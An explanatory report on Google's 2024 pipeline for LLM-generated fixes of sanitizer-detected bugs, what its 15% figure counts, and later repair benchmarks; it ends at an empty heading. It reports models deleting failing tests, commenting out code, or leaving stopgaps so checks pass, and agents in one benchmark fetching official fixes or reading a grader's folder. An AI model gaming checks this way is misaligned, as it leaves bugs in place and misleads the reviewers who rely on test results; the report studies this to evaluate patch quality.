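# Google's 2024 report on AI-generated patches for sanitizer-detected bugs

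## How did Google's pipeline turn a sanitizer report into a patch?

On 31 January 2024 Google published *AI-powered patching*, a technical report by Jan Nowakowski and Jan Keller. It describes an automated pipeline that used a model based on Gemini, Google's family of large language models (LLMs), to fix 15% of the bugs that sanitizers had found in the company's code during unit tests. An LLM is an AI model trained on text and code that produces text or code in reply to a prompt. A sanitizer adds checks to a program that detect certain errors, such as memory misuse, when the code runs. A unit test runs one small part of a program on inputs an engineer has chosen and checks the result. The pipeline took the errors that sanitizers reported, prompted an LLM for patches (changes to source code meant to fix a bug), tested them automatically and sent those that passed to human reviewers.

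A backlog of unfixed bugs motivated the patching work. On its security blog, Google (2024) presented the work alongside a tool that uses LLMs to improve fuzzing, running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to provoke crashes. That tool had already found two new vulnerabilities in cJSON and libplist, widely used projects that people had been fuzzing for years. Finding more bugs creates more to fix, and fixes were already falling behind. In *Secure by Design*, a Google report on memory errors, Rebert and Kern (2024) give the example of syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating-system kernels. It had found more than 5,000 bugs in Linux, hundreds of which were open at any given time, and the number of open bugs had been growing since 2017.

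### What a sanitizer reports

Most sanitizers have two parts. The compiler inserts extra instructions into the program, and a library that runs alongside the program keeps the records those instructions check. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) described the first of Google's sanitizers. For every eight bytes of the program's memory, the tool keeps one "shadow" byte, which it finds by dividing the memory address by eight and adding a constant. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes, a value k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k, and a negative value means that it may use none. Before each read or write, the inserted instructions look up the shadow byte and stop the program if the access is not allowed.

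AddressSanitizer catches invalid memory accesses by putting a strip of off-limits memory around every object, marking freed memory as off-limits, and delaying its reuse. When the program accesses off-limits memory, it halts and prints a report with the kind of error, the file and line, and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress, innermost first.

Other sanitizers watch for other things, and Nowakowski and Keller name four types of error that their pipeline fixed most often. In order of success rate, highest first, they are:

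- Use of an uninitialized value: the program reads memory before anything has written a value there.
- Data race: two threads of a program access the same variable at the same time, at least one of them writing, with nothing to coordinate them.
- Buffer overflow: the program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for an object.
- Temporal memory error: the program uses an object outside its lifetime, for instance through a pointer to a local variable whose block of code has already ended.

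Any of these may be harmless in practice, or may give an attacker a way in. The sanitizer's report does not settle which.

### Why the bugs wait

Unit tests often run before a change merges into the main codebase, according to *Testing Code*, a chapter by Ames, Ivančić and colleagues in a Google book. A developer whose change breaks a test finds out at once and has to deal with it. Google's sanitizer checks ran later, on code that had already merged, probably in part because sanitizers slow programs down. The manuals from LLVM, the compiler project that hosts these tools, give a typical slowdown of three times for *MemorySanitizer* and five to fifteen times for *ThreadSanitizer*, which detects data races.

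A bug in merged code doesn't block anyone's work, so it waits to be fixed. Nowakowski and Keller say that the median time to fix such bugs is longer than for bugs caught before merging, but they don't give either figure. In an interview for Dark Reading's *AI-Generated Patches Could Ease Developer, Operations Workload*, Keller said that engineers would rather build something new than return to old sanitizer bugs.

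These bugs are dull for people but suit automation fairly well. According to a later Google paper, *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025), machine-filed reports in the company's internal issue tracker typically include the kind of error and instructions for reproducing it. A repair system therefore starts with a failing test, which it can run again once it has a candidate patch. Reports written by users or colleagues often include neither the kind of error nor the instructions.

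### Finding the bug

Nowakowski and Keller divide the work into five steps: find the bug, reproduce and isolate it, generate fixes, test them, and put the best one before human reviewers. A small invented example in C++ can go through all five. The function below counts failed results, and it calls a helper in another directory that stops counting at 1,000. (The numbers on the left are line numbers, and the usual header lines are missing.)

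```
base/capped.cc
1  void AddCapped(int* count) {
2    if (*count < 1000) ++*count;
3  }

stats/tally.cc
1  int CountFailures(const std::vector<bool>& results) {
2    int failures;
3    for (bool failed : results)
4      if (failed) AddCapped(&failures);
5    return failures;
6  }

stats/tally_test.cc
1  TEST(TallyTest, CountsFailures) {
2    EXPECT_EQ(CountFailures({true, false, true}), 2);
3  }
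```

The counter on line 2 of `tally.cc` has no starting value. C++ does not set local integers to zero, so counting begins from whatever that piece of memory last held. If that value happens to be zero, the test passes and the change merges.

Google's detection service runs during off-peak hours over all of the company's C/C++, Java and Go projects. When it reaches this test with MemorySanitizer switched on, the program stops inside the helper, because using an uninitialized value to decide a branch is one of the events that set off a report. The output, also invented but in the tool's usual form, would look roughly like this:

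```
WARNING: MemorySanitizer: use-of-uninitialized-value
    #0 in AddCapped base/capped.cc:2
    #1 in CountFailures stats/tally.cc:4
    #2 in TallyTest_CountsFailures_Test::TestBody stats/tally_test.cc:2
```

Nowakowski and Keller write that this step should keep all the information from the test run, especially the stack trace, because later steps use it. They also say the test must be easy to repeat, because some bugs appear only on some runs and the service may need several attempts to catch them. Rerunning the test also shows whether somebody has already fixed the code, since there may be a delay before the pipeline attempts a fix.

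### Choosing the file

Google's codebase is far larger than an LLM's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the pipeline had to select the relevant part. Most single files did fit, so the two engineers had the pipeline pick the file most likely to need changing and put its entire contents in the prompt. They suggest using single functions or class definitions for models with a shorter context. A whole file is more likely to include the faulty code, since the declaration at fault may be far from the function named in the trace.

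Picking the file to fix is hard because the code that triggers the sanitizer is often not the code at fault. In the example, the program stops in `capped.cc`, which doesn't contain the bug. MemorySanitizer can optionally trace where the uninitialized value came from, but this slows the program by a further factor of 1.5 to 2. For a data race, ThreadSanitizer reports two conflicting accesses, each with its own stack trace, and the missing synchronization might belong at either one or somewhere else.

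The engineers tried three ways of choosing which file to give the LLM. The first was a rule of thumb that picked the first file in the stack trace from the same directory as the test. In the example, this rule skips `base/capped.cc` and correctly picks `stats/tally.cc`. But if the helper had also been in `stats/`, the rule would have picked it instead, and the LLM would have received a file without the bug.

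Next they asked the LLM which file in the trace to fix, given the sanitizer error. That worked less well than they had hoped, although they thought a model with the right training could do it. They settled on a small machine-learning model of their own, trained on thousands of similar past bugs. It scores each file on how likely the file is to contain the code that needs changing, and the scores determine which files the pipeline sends to the LLM and in what order. If the top-ranked file yields no working fix, the pipeline can try the next one.

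Nowakowski and Keller don't report how often each method found the right file, though this matters because an attempt with the wrong file would fail however good the LLM was. The pipeline also couldn't yet handle bugs that needed coordinated changes in several files; they list multi-file fixes as work in progress.

### Generating the fix

Once it has a file, the pipeline prompts an LLM for a fix. Nowakowski and Keller found that showing the model exactly where the error occurred worked better than simply supplying the stack trace and the code. They attribute this to LLMs at the time having trouble connecting the trace to the code. A stack trace is a list of function names, some of them rather abstract, and the model has to work out which lines of the file they refer to before it can start on the bug. The pipeline can do this mechanically, since the trace already gives file names and line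 numbers.

According to reading notes by the security engineer Darshan Patil, the prompt in *AI-powered patching* gave the model a role and included a comment in the code, at the line from the stack trace, asking for a fix to the error originating there. In the example, that comment would presumably go by line 4 of `tally.cc`, where the trace passes through the file. The defect is two lines higher, so the model still has some reasoning to do, but over a much shorter distance.

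The engineers advise against spending much time on prompt wording. They used slightly different prompts for different models, all with the same structure, and found that tailoring prompts to individual bugs made too little difference to justify the effort.

The choice of model mattered much more. The team started with a general LLM trained on text and code, and with a smaller coding model built with Google's T5X software. These gave a baseline of around 5% successful fixes. Keller told Dark Reading that the team had not known whether the idea would work and was happy with a single-digit rate. The best result, 15%, came from a Gemini-based model trained on various coding tasks. Its training data included several thousand earlier sanitizer fixes, and its general capabilities were similar to those of Gemini Pro, which was then publicly available.

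It is unclear how much of the tripling came from those past fixes and how much from a stronger model. The Gemini-based model differed from the earlier ones in more than its training examples, and Nowakowski and Keller give no result for the same model without those examples. The fixes would have shown the model what repairs look like in Google's own code and with its own libraries. Some of the patches do suggest such familiarity, since the model initialized matrices and images with the appropriate library methods instead of just writing in a zero.

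Few organizations have thousands of old sanitizer fixes to train on. For those without them, the engineers suggest few-shot prompting, which means including a few solved cases in the prompt. They also recommend building the pipeline so that users can switch to a new model just by changing a name on the command line.

For the example, a competent model should propose a one-line change to line 2:

```
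int failures = 0;
```

### Testing it

The pipeline can't test an LLM's reply directly because the reply is text, not a program. It has to turn the reply into a commit, a change packaged for testing and submission, without a person copying and pasting, and two problems make this difficult.

LLMs often add text around the code, such as an explanation of what they changed. This text can be useful as a commit message, but it won't compile, so the prompt can show examples of the desired output format or tell the model to enclose its code in special symbols that a simple filter can detect to extract the code.

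The model may also return only the part it changed, without showing where it goes in the file. Asking for several unchanged lines before and after the change fixes this. If the model returns the first three lines of `CountFailures`, with the new line in the middle, a script can match the outer two against the file and replace what is between them.

The pipeline then runs automated tests and sanitizer checks on the modified code. It needs both because a patch can pass one and fail the other. With the counter starting at zero, the helper raises it to 1 and then to 2, the unit test passes and MemorySanitizer reports no error. If the model had instead written `int failures = 1;`, the value would be initialized and MemorySanitizer would still report no error, but the function would return 3 and the unit test would fail. Keller told Dark Reading that the automated build environment filtered out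 a large portion of invalid patches, some because the patched software no longer ran and some because the bug was still there. Eitan Worcel, who runs Mobb, a startup that automates code fixing, considered this filtering the main advantage of Google's approach. Without it, he thought, the labour would move from finding bugs to testing patches.

The test results also showed that different models were better at fixing different types of error, so the engineers had the pipeline try several in sequence, giving each a few attempts before moving on. Because the checking was automatic, a failed attempt took up nobody's time. When an attempt failed, the pipeline tried again, but the engineers don't describe any step that gave the model the error message from the failed test.

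### Sending it to people

Nowakowski and Keller insist that a human must review every machine-generated fix, even one that passes all the tests. For example, suppose the model had changed line 2 of the counter to `static int failures;`. In C++ a static variable starts at zero, so the sanitizer would report nothing, and the first call would return 2, so the test would pass. But a static variable also keeps its value between calls, so the second call would start from the first one's total and the program would report failures that never happened. The automated checks in the example would miss this because the test calls the function only once, but a C++ programmer reading the patch would probably catch it.

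After the automated filter, people reviewed the commits in two rounds. The first round rejected 10–20% of them. The rest went to the code owners, the engineers responsible for each part of the codebase, who accepted nearly all of them. For the invented bug, the code owner would see a single changed line, check that a count of failures should start at zero, and approve the change.

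## What does the 15% figure count, and how good were the fixes?

The 15% is a share of bugs. The other percentages in *AI-powered patching* are shares of patches at later stages, and a reader who mixes them up could conclude that 95% of the model's fixes worked, or that reviewers threw out 85% of them. Nowakowski and Keller give five numbers:

- The pipeline fixed 15% of the bugs.
- First-round reviewers rejected about 10–20% of the commits that the pipeline generated.
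- Code owners accepted about 95% of the remaining commits without discussion.
- Several hundred commits had entered Google's codebase by January 2024, and several hundred more were on their way.
- An engineer would have spent an average of two hours creating each commit.

### Before or after review

Nowakowski and Keller don't say when a fix counts as successful. The automated tests discarded many patches, so the 15% is clearly not a share of all the patches the model wrote. It could be the share of bugs for which some patch passed the tests, or the share for which a human reviewer also approved the patch. The table shows both possibilities for an invented batch of 1,000 bugs, assuming one commit per bug.

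| Bugs (out of 1,000) with a patch that... | If the 15% is from before review | If the 15% is from after first review |
|---|---|---|
| passed the automated tests | 150 | 167–188 |
| survived the first human review | 120–135 | 150 |
| code owners accepted without discussion | 114–128 | 143 |

If the 15% counts patches that passed the tests, then 12–13.5% of bugs had a patch that survived first review. If it counts patches that survived review, then the model passed the tests on about 17–19% of bugs. The first reading seems a little more likely, because the team compared several models, starting from the 5% baseline, and automated tests would have been the easy way to score them. However, the introduction says that fixing 15% resulted in "hundreds of bugs patched", which sounds like a count of finished work. The two readings differ by only a few percentage points.

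The larger uncertainty is what the 15% is a share of. In their introduction, Nowakowski and Keller describe it as 15% of "sanitizer bugs discovered during unit tests", which sounds like all of them. Later they describe it as 15% of "vulnerabilities in the experiment", which could be a selection. They don't say how many bugs they tried to fix. If "several hundred" means 300, then 600 commits had entered the codebase or were on their way, which at 15% implies around 4,000 bugs. That is believable for a company that finds many thousands of new bugs a year. But the pipeline couldn't handle fixes that spanned several files, and the team may have set such bugs aside first. If it had excluded half of all bugs as unsuitable, the pipeline would have fixed only 7.5% of the total.

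The report also gives no separate fix rates by error type or programming language. The two engineers rank uninitialized values first, but an average of 15% could mean 40% on those and almost nothing on the rest, or similar rates across all types. They don't say how severe the bugs were or how many an attacker could have exploited. A wrong failure count in an internal tool would count the same toward the total as a buffer overflow in a program that reads files from strangers.

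### Bad fixes that tests can miss

First-round reviewers rejected commits that were false positives, which did not fix the problem, or bad solutions, which reduced the quality of the code. Nowakowski and Keller describe three kinds of bad suggestion.

In some cases the model removed the failing test instead of fixing the bug. In the earlier example of the counter with no starting value, it would have deleted `TallyTest`. With no test to run, MemorySanitizer would report no error, but the bug would remain in every program that called `CountFailures`. The pipeline gave the model one file at a time, so in these cases the pipeline had presumably picked the test file. A simple rule could block patches that delete tests, but it couldn't forbid all edits to test files, because sometimes the bug is in the test.

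Another suggestion dealt with a data race by making the code run sequentially, with the comment "cannot run in parallel because it causes a data race". This removes the race but also the parallelism, which was presumably there to make the program faster. Unit tests might not reveal a slowdown, because they mostly check whether a result is right and their inputs are small.

The model also proposed provisional fixes. Engineers sometimes commit a temporary change with a "TODO" comment and plan to return to it after more urgent work. The two engineers explain that a model will learn this habit unless someone filters such examples out of its training data. A stopgap can pass every test, since comments don't affect test results, but it leaves the real repair for later.

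Elie Bursztein, who leads cybersecurity research at Google DeepMind, described a fourth kind of bad fix in his conference talk *How Large Models Are Reshaping the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2024). He said the model sometimes commented out code to make the problem go away. He also gave better examples, including a patch that fixed a race by adding a mutex, a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. Overall, he judged patching accuracy to be nowhere near the level needed for production. He presumably meant production without human review, since hundreds of the patches were already in Google's codebase.

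Deleting or disabling code is an easy way to satisfy both the sanitizer and the remaining tests. More tests would catch some of these patches, but tests can't generally establish that a patch behaves the same as a correct fix, which is why Rondon and colleagues graded patches by hand in their later study at Google. Nowakowski and Keller propose improving the sample solutions used in training. That should reduce the TODOs, but it may not stop the model from deleting tests unless Google's engineers had also deleted tests in the original samples.

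### Why code owners accepted 95%

Code owners accepted the AI-generated patches at a higher rate than code written by people, which often provokes questions and comments. Nowakowski and Keller suggest this may be because their team had already filtered out most of the bad suggestions, or because reviewers trusted the patches more knowing a machine had produced them.

Filtering must explain part of the 95% acceptance rate. If code owners had seen every commit, rejected the same 10–20% that the first round rejected, and accepted 95% of the rest, their acceptance rate would have been about 76–86%. A later Google repair system, described in *Abstain and Validate* (2025), skipped bugs it was unlikely to solve and discarded patches that were unlikely to be right. For bugs reported by people, this filtering raised the share of correct patches among those shown to developers from about one in ten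 to one in two.

The comparison with human code is also rather loose. Nowakowski and Keller compare the patches with "human-generated code changes", apparently of all kinds. A new feature gives a reviewer much more to ask about than a line that sets a variable to zero. Sanitizer fixes of similar size written by engineers would be a fairer control group, but the paper includes no such group.

Over-trust is harder to assess. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. These answers are self-reported and were given two years after Google's report, mostly by people outside Google, so they are weak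 evidence of what busy code owners did in 2024.

Experiments avoid the problem of self-reporting, and Rahman and colleagues summarize two that varied the label on the code. In one, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labeled as machine-written. In the other, the label had no clear effect on 385 developers, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Neither result suggests that people accept code just because it comes from a machine.

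Reviewers might still be too easy on code that looks tidy. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of online discussions among practitioners, quotes one commenter's complaint that reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". That is one person's impression, and it probably applies less to a one-line fix than to a long change. If code owners knew about the earlier checks, they may also have relied on them, which would be reasonable up to a point.

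Careful reviewers can disagree about whether a patch is valid, so one reviewer's approval is limited evidence that a fix is good. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three Google researchers independently judged 52 patches for five sanitizer bugs. Every patch had passed the test that reproduced its bug. The researchers read the same bug reports and the developers' own fixes, and each wrote down what a valid fix would need. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed about the root cause and about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and some disagreements arose because one of them had misunderstood the code. When three new raters worked from shared written requirements, agreement rose to 0.66.

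Code owners know their code better than these raters did, and five bugs is a small sample. Still, if specialists disagree this much when judging patches as a research task, "accepted without discussion" means little more than that one person saw nothing worth objecting to.

The 95% acceptance rate is most likely due to the patches being mostly short and people having already removed the worst ones. Google could have tested whether reviewers trusted the patches too much by hiding who wrote each one or including some known bad ones. A simpler check would be to count how many accepted commits engineers later reverted, but Nowakowski and Keller don't report that either.

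### How much time the pipeline saved

According to Nowakowski and Keller, the pipeline takes seconds to create a patch that would have taken an engineer two hours. For a hypothetical 300 accepted commits, that comes to 600 hours of engineering time, or 15 forty-hour weeks. This fits their claim that automating even a small fraction of fixes saves months of engineering effort.

But the seconds cover only the writing of the patch. To end up with 300 accepted commits, first-round reviewers would have had to read about 350 to 395, given the rejection rates at both stages. At a guess of 15 minutes each, that takes 90 to 100 hours and leaves a saving of about 500. (Code owners' time doesn't change the sum much, since they would have had to review a colleague's fix as well.)

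Building the pipeline also took time. Nowakowski and Keller thank two colleagues who helped implement it, so at least four people worked on it. If each spent just four weeks, that would be 640 hours, more than the total time saved on the first 300 commits. Google also had to train the models and pay for the computing, including the failed attempts on the other 85% of bugs. The pipeline may well have taken more time than it saved over the first few hundred commits, but it could easily save time in the long run, because most of the building happens once and new bugs keep arriving.

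The two-hour estimate is doubtful, since the engineers don't explain where it comes from. If it is an average for all sanitizer fixes, it is probably too high for the ones the pipeline managed, which included many uninitialized values. If each fix took an engineer half an hour, 300 fixes would save 150 hours, and first-round review would use up most of that. Fixing a bug that would otherwise have sat in the queue for years improves the program but saves no engineer's time. The engineers also say that automation closes potential vulnerabilities faster, but they give no repair times from before or after it was introduced.

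Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that AI tools can make a patch less work to produce without making it less work to review. They cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Google's code owners seem to have avoided this extra work, probably because the first-round reviewers had already done much of it.

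### How the figure changed in retelling

Nowakowski and Keller switch between "bugs" and "vulnerabilities", although a bug found by a sanitizer may be of no use to an attacker. The sanitizers detected hundreds of uninitialized values, data races and buffer overflows, and the LLM wrote patches, but Dark Reading wrote that the LLM "detected" the bugs. The same article says a patch passed if the software continued to run, though Keller explains a paragraph later that the bug also had to be gone.

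The 15% in *AI-powered patching* refers to bugs found in unit tests, and the paper mentions fuzzing only as a future use. Google's security blog was less clear about where the bugs came from. In it, Google described a pipeline that takes in vulnerabilities "such as those caught by fuzzing" and said that it resolved 15% of "the targeted bugs". When Meta released a benchmark for repairing bugs found by fuzzing in April 2025, its engineers credited Google with a 15% fix rate on "fuzzing crashes".

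This change matters because bugs found by fuzzing tend to be harder to fix than bugs found by unit tests. A unit test runs a small piece of code on inputs an engineer chose, so the fault is often nearby. A fuzzer may crash a program with strange input that has passed through many functions, and the code at fault may not appear in the stack trace at all. Meta's engineers point out that fuzzing bugs are also more likely than ordinary test failures to be security vulnerabilities. A 15% fix rate on fuzzing bugs would have been more impressive.

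Bursztein's talk qualified the figure differently, saying that the model had patched 15% of the "simple" vulnerabilities that sanitizers found. Since this came from inside Google, "simple" might mean that the team did leave out harder bugs, though it might just be loose wording on a slide. SC Media's *RSAC 2024* (2024) reported the results he presented as mixed. Unesa's *Revolutionizing Cybersecurity*, an Indonesian university's summary of a news article about the talk, called the work a "game-changer". It said that Google gave the model 1,000 simple vulnerabilities in C and C++ code and that people approved 15% of the patches, which makes the figure a share of patches rather than of bugs. Even as a share of bugs, 15% of 1,000 is only 150 fixes, fewer than the several hundred commits already in Google's codebase. The 1,000 bugs may have been one smaller trial within the project, or the number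 may have been misreported between the talk and the summary.

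## Do later systems fix a larger share of bugs?

Reported fix rates for later systems are well above 15%, and some systems stop more than 90% of the crashes they work on. Much of that rise is probably real, because LLMs became far better at programming after January 2024. But the newer rates also depend on which bugs researchers picked for testing and what they counted as a fix. They often counted a bug as fixed once the program stopped crashing.

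### Google's next system

The closest successor is Passerine, an LLM agent that Rondon and colleagues built and tested at Google and described in January 2025. At each step, the LLM writes a short piece of reasoning, gives one command and sees the result before choosing the next. Its five commands show a file, search Google's code, edit lines, build and run a test, and end the attempt.

Unlike the 2024 pipeline, Passerine can search for the right file while it works on a bug. On the invented counter bug, it could run the test, open `capped.cc`, find nothing wrong and move on to `tally.cc`. If its first edit failed the test, the error message would go into the next prompt.

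Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no extra training on Google's past fixes. Rondon and colleagues tested it on 178 bugs that Google's engineers had already fixed. People had reported 78 of them, sanitizers had found 50, and the other 50 came from a tool that looks for tests whose results depend on the order they run in. Passerine made 20 separate attempts at each bug, each with up to 25 steps.

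Passerine produced at least one plausible patch for 39 of the 50 sanitizer bugs (78%), meaning that the test that reproduced the bug now passed. For 31 of the 50 (62%), at least one patch was also valid, meaning that human judges found it equivalent in behaviour to the developers' own fix. The gap between the plausible and valid rates was much wider for the order-dependent tests, at 68% and 24%. Rondon and colleagues think the plausibility check was too lenient for these tests because it tried only the one ordering that had failed.

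### Why 62% is not four times 15%

Every bug in the Passerine set had a known fix of fewer than 150 lines. Its test had to fail consistently before the fix and pass consistently after it. This may have excluded some data races, which often appear only on some runs. The researchers also excluded bugs whose fix depended on a name or text that nobody could have inferred from the code or the bug report.

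The Passerine team filtered its bugs because it wanted a stable set for improving the agent. It thought a random sample would be useful for comparing populations of bugs but would help little in designing a better agent. The 2024 report's 15% may describe something much closer to a whole population. Suppose that only a quarter of the sanitizer bugs in Google's queue could pass Passerine's filters, and that Passerine would fix 62% of those and none of the others. Its fix rate on the whole queue would be 15.5%. The quarter is invented, and the 2024 team may have filtered its bugs too, but filtering alone could produce a difference this large.

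The number of attempts also affects the success rate. If each attempt had a 7.3% chance of producing a plausible patch, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once on 78% of bugs (1 − 0.927²⁰ ≈ 0.78). Bugs vary in difficulty, so the true average per attempt must be higher than 7.3%, but it could still be far below 78%. The 2024 pipeline also made more than one attempt per bug.

Twenty attempts also take a lot of computation. An attempt on a sanitizer bug averaged 19.4 model calls, with about 180,000 characters of input per call, so 20 attempts take nearly 400 calls and 70 million characters of input. The 62% figure also assumes that the valid patch is always chosen from the results, but someone still has to identify it.

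Even so, the two systems are not equal, because Passerine managed without training on past sanitizer fixes and was good at finding where to make a fix. Of its failed attempts at machine-reported bugs, 53.8% still edited the correct file. The 2024 team had trained a separate model to find the file to edit.

### Patches that stop the crash and little else

Judging patches by hand is slow, so most later studies check them automatically. They run the patched program on a proof of concept, an input that triggered the bug, and pass the patch if the program no longer crashes.

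*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a patch that passes this check but leaves the flaw in place. The flaw is in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. When a program calls a function with 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into one array. A wrong constant made it skip this step in one case with exactly 15 arguments. The code that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as the packed array and read memory it should not have.

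The developers corrected the condition in the compiler, but an AI agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array. This stops the reported crash, but the compiler still doesn't pack the arguments. A similar call to another function still reads bad memory. If the first argument is an array, the program continues with the wrong arguments and reports no error.

A patch can also stop a crash by rejecting valid input. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP handled both endpoints as text when neither was. PHP's developers fixed the condition that decides whether to handle the endpoints as text. A more defensive patch would raise an error unless both endpoints were text. Both patches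 stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting the `'0'` to a number.

To find out how often this happens, the three Northwestern University researchers collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. They ran the AI patches for each bug against the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fix. Patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tried, stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only 60.7%. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests.

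In Le and colleagues' figures, the share of bugs with patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose by 17 percentage points between Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, from 43.8%, while the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 points, from 77.7%. They write that the stricter test score improves much more slowly than the crash score as models get better, but this holds only as a proportion of the older model's failures. Opus 4.7 eliminated over half of the failures to stop a crash, but under a third of the failures on the maintainers' tests.

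PatchBench, from the University of Maryland, uses harder bugs. Shen and colleagues chose 213 tasks in C and C++ for which the correct fix lies outside the functions named in the stack trace, so that an agent can't simply patch the place where the program crashed. A patch must also withstand other crashing inputs, and the program must give the same output on harmless inputs as it does with a reference fix. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the original crashes but fully solved 59.2% of the tasks. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents tested.

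### Agents that found the answer

Old public bugs usually have public fixes, and an agent may find one. In separate trials with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Le and colleagues recorded three ways this could happen:

- With web search on, the agent downloaded the official fix within its first few actions, and later cited the page.
- With the project's full version history available, it found an earlier fix containing the change it needed and copied it almost line for line.
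- With access to a folder meant for the grading software, it found the path to the official patch and made the same edits.

A sensible engineer would search the history, so doing so is hardly misconduct, but the resulting score measures search rather than repair. The default setup blocks all three routes.

Blocking them doesn't help if the model saw the fix during training. On an older set of 300 public bugs, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own, compared with 11% when the same models worked without an agent's tools. They take this as a sign of memorization. Some of the resemblance may instead reflect competence, since a simple bug often has one obvious fix and an agent that can explore the code is more likely to find it. For PatchBench, they moved old bugs into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the surrounding code so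 that a memorized patch would no longer fit.

Smaller details of a test can also change the score. When Le and colleagues told an agent how to build and test the C and C++ projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92% with the same model. The share passing the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%.

### The dispute over FLAWED

The password-manager company 1Password reported a much lower figure in August 2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. They chose only vulnerabilities with complex official fixes, which spanned several files, functions or code paths.

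The two models made 6,480 attempts under varying instructions and working conditions, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The company gives the results for the rest in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without harming anything else.
- 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved.
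- 53.9% left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both.

One of the six vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, where malicious input could reach a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often neutralized selected characters in the input, but an attacker may find another input that this filter misses. A correct fix would have replaced the component with a restricted version.

Trail of Bits, a security company, replied in September with a post called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's guide for open-source developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the company objected that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the study used the models' default reasoning settings instead of the highest. By Trail of Bits' count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the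 task, though the company added that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

Trail of Bits has a stake in the matter because it works with OpenAI on a project to find and fix bugs in open-source software, and Mierczuk and colleagues had criticized two of the project's patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests from the project's first week. All three critics came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, according to *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) by Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits.

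1Password used the misleading prompts deliberately, to simulate developers who have misunderstood a bug. The prompts explain only a little of the low score. The share of clean fixes rose to just 31% with correct, carefully checked guidance and fell to 15% with incorrect guidance. The complaint about settings is stronger, and 1Password now accepts that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

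Grading is another weak point. Each patch got one grade from the model that wrote it and one from the other model, and the reported figures average the two grades. If both models were too harsh or too lenient, the 26% figure would be off by an unknown amount.

The study also doesn't compare the models with people. In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, Davi Ottenheimer argues that the paper discusses human fixes in two codebases and that the first human fix was defective in both. Two cases can't establish a human success rate, but people also sometimes fail to fix complex vulnerabilities, and a score of 26% would be more impressive if people scored 40% than if they scored 95%.

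### What each measure can show

The four studies all have one score for stopping the known failure and a lower one for a proper repair.

| Study | Bugs | Stopped the known failure | Passed a stricter check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rondon and colleagues | 50 sanitizer bugs at Google | 78% | 62% | People compared the patch with the developers' fix |
| Le and colleagues, Opus 4.7 | 112 public bugs | 90% | 61% | Maintainers' tests |
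| Shen and colleagues, Codex | 213 altered public bugs | 97% | 59% | More inputs, matching output and project tests |
| Mierczuk and colleagues | 6 complex vulnerabilities | 86% (Trail of Bits' count) | 26% | Two LLMs graded the patch |

A correct patch must stop the known failure, so the share of patches that do so is roughly an upper limit on the share that are correct. This share is easy to measure and hard to dispute. But it doesn't measure whether other inputs can still trigger the same flaw, or whether the patch now rejects valid inputs.

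Maintainers' tests catch some of those problems, but they can also fail a sound patch, for example when they check for a particular error message. Le and colleagues recommend reading the score as a lower bound on patch quality. The bound isn't strict, because a wrong patch may happen to pass. Human judges can recognize a correct fix that looks nothing like the original, though they often disagree with one another.

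The scores depend partly on which bugs were chosen, since Passerine's filters removed many hard cases, while PatchBench and FLAWED deliberately left out easy ones. An uninitialized value with a one-line fix would hardly ever qualify for FLAWED, yet uninitialized values were the type of bug Google's 2024 pipeline fixed best. A current agent would probably fix considerably more than 26% or even 59% of the bugs in an ordinary sanitizer backlog, at least among the simple ones.

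### No repeat on an unfiltered queue

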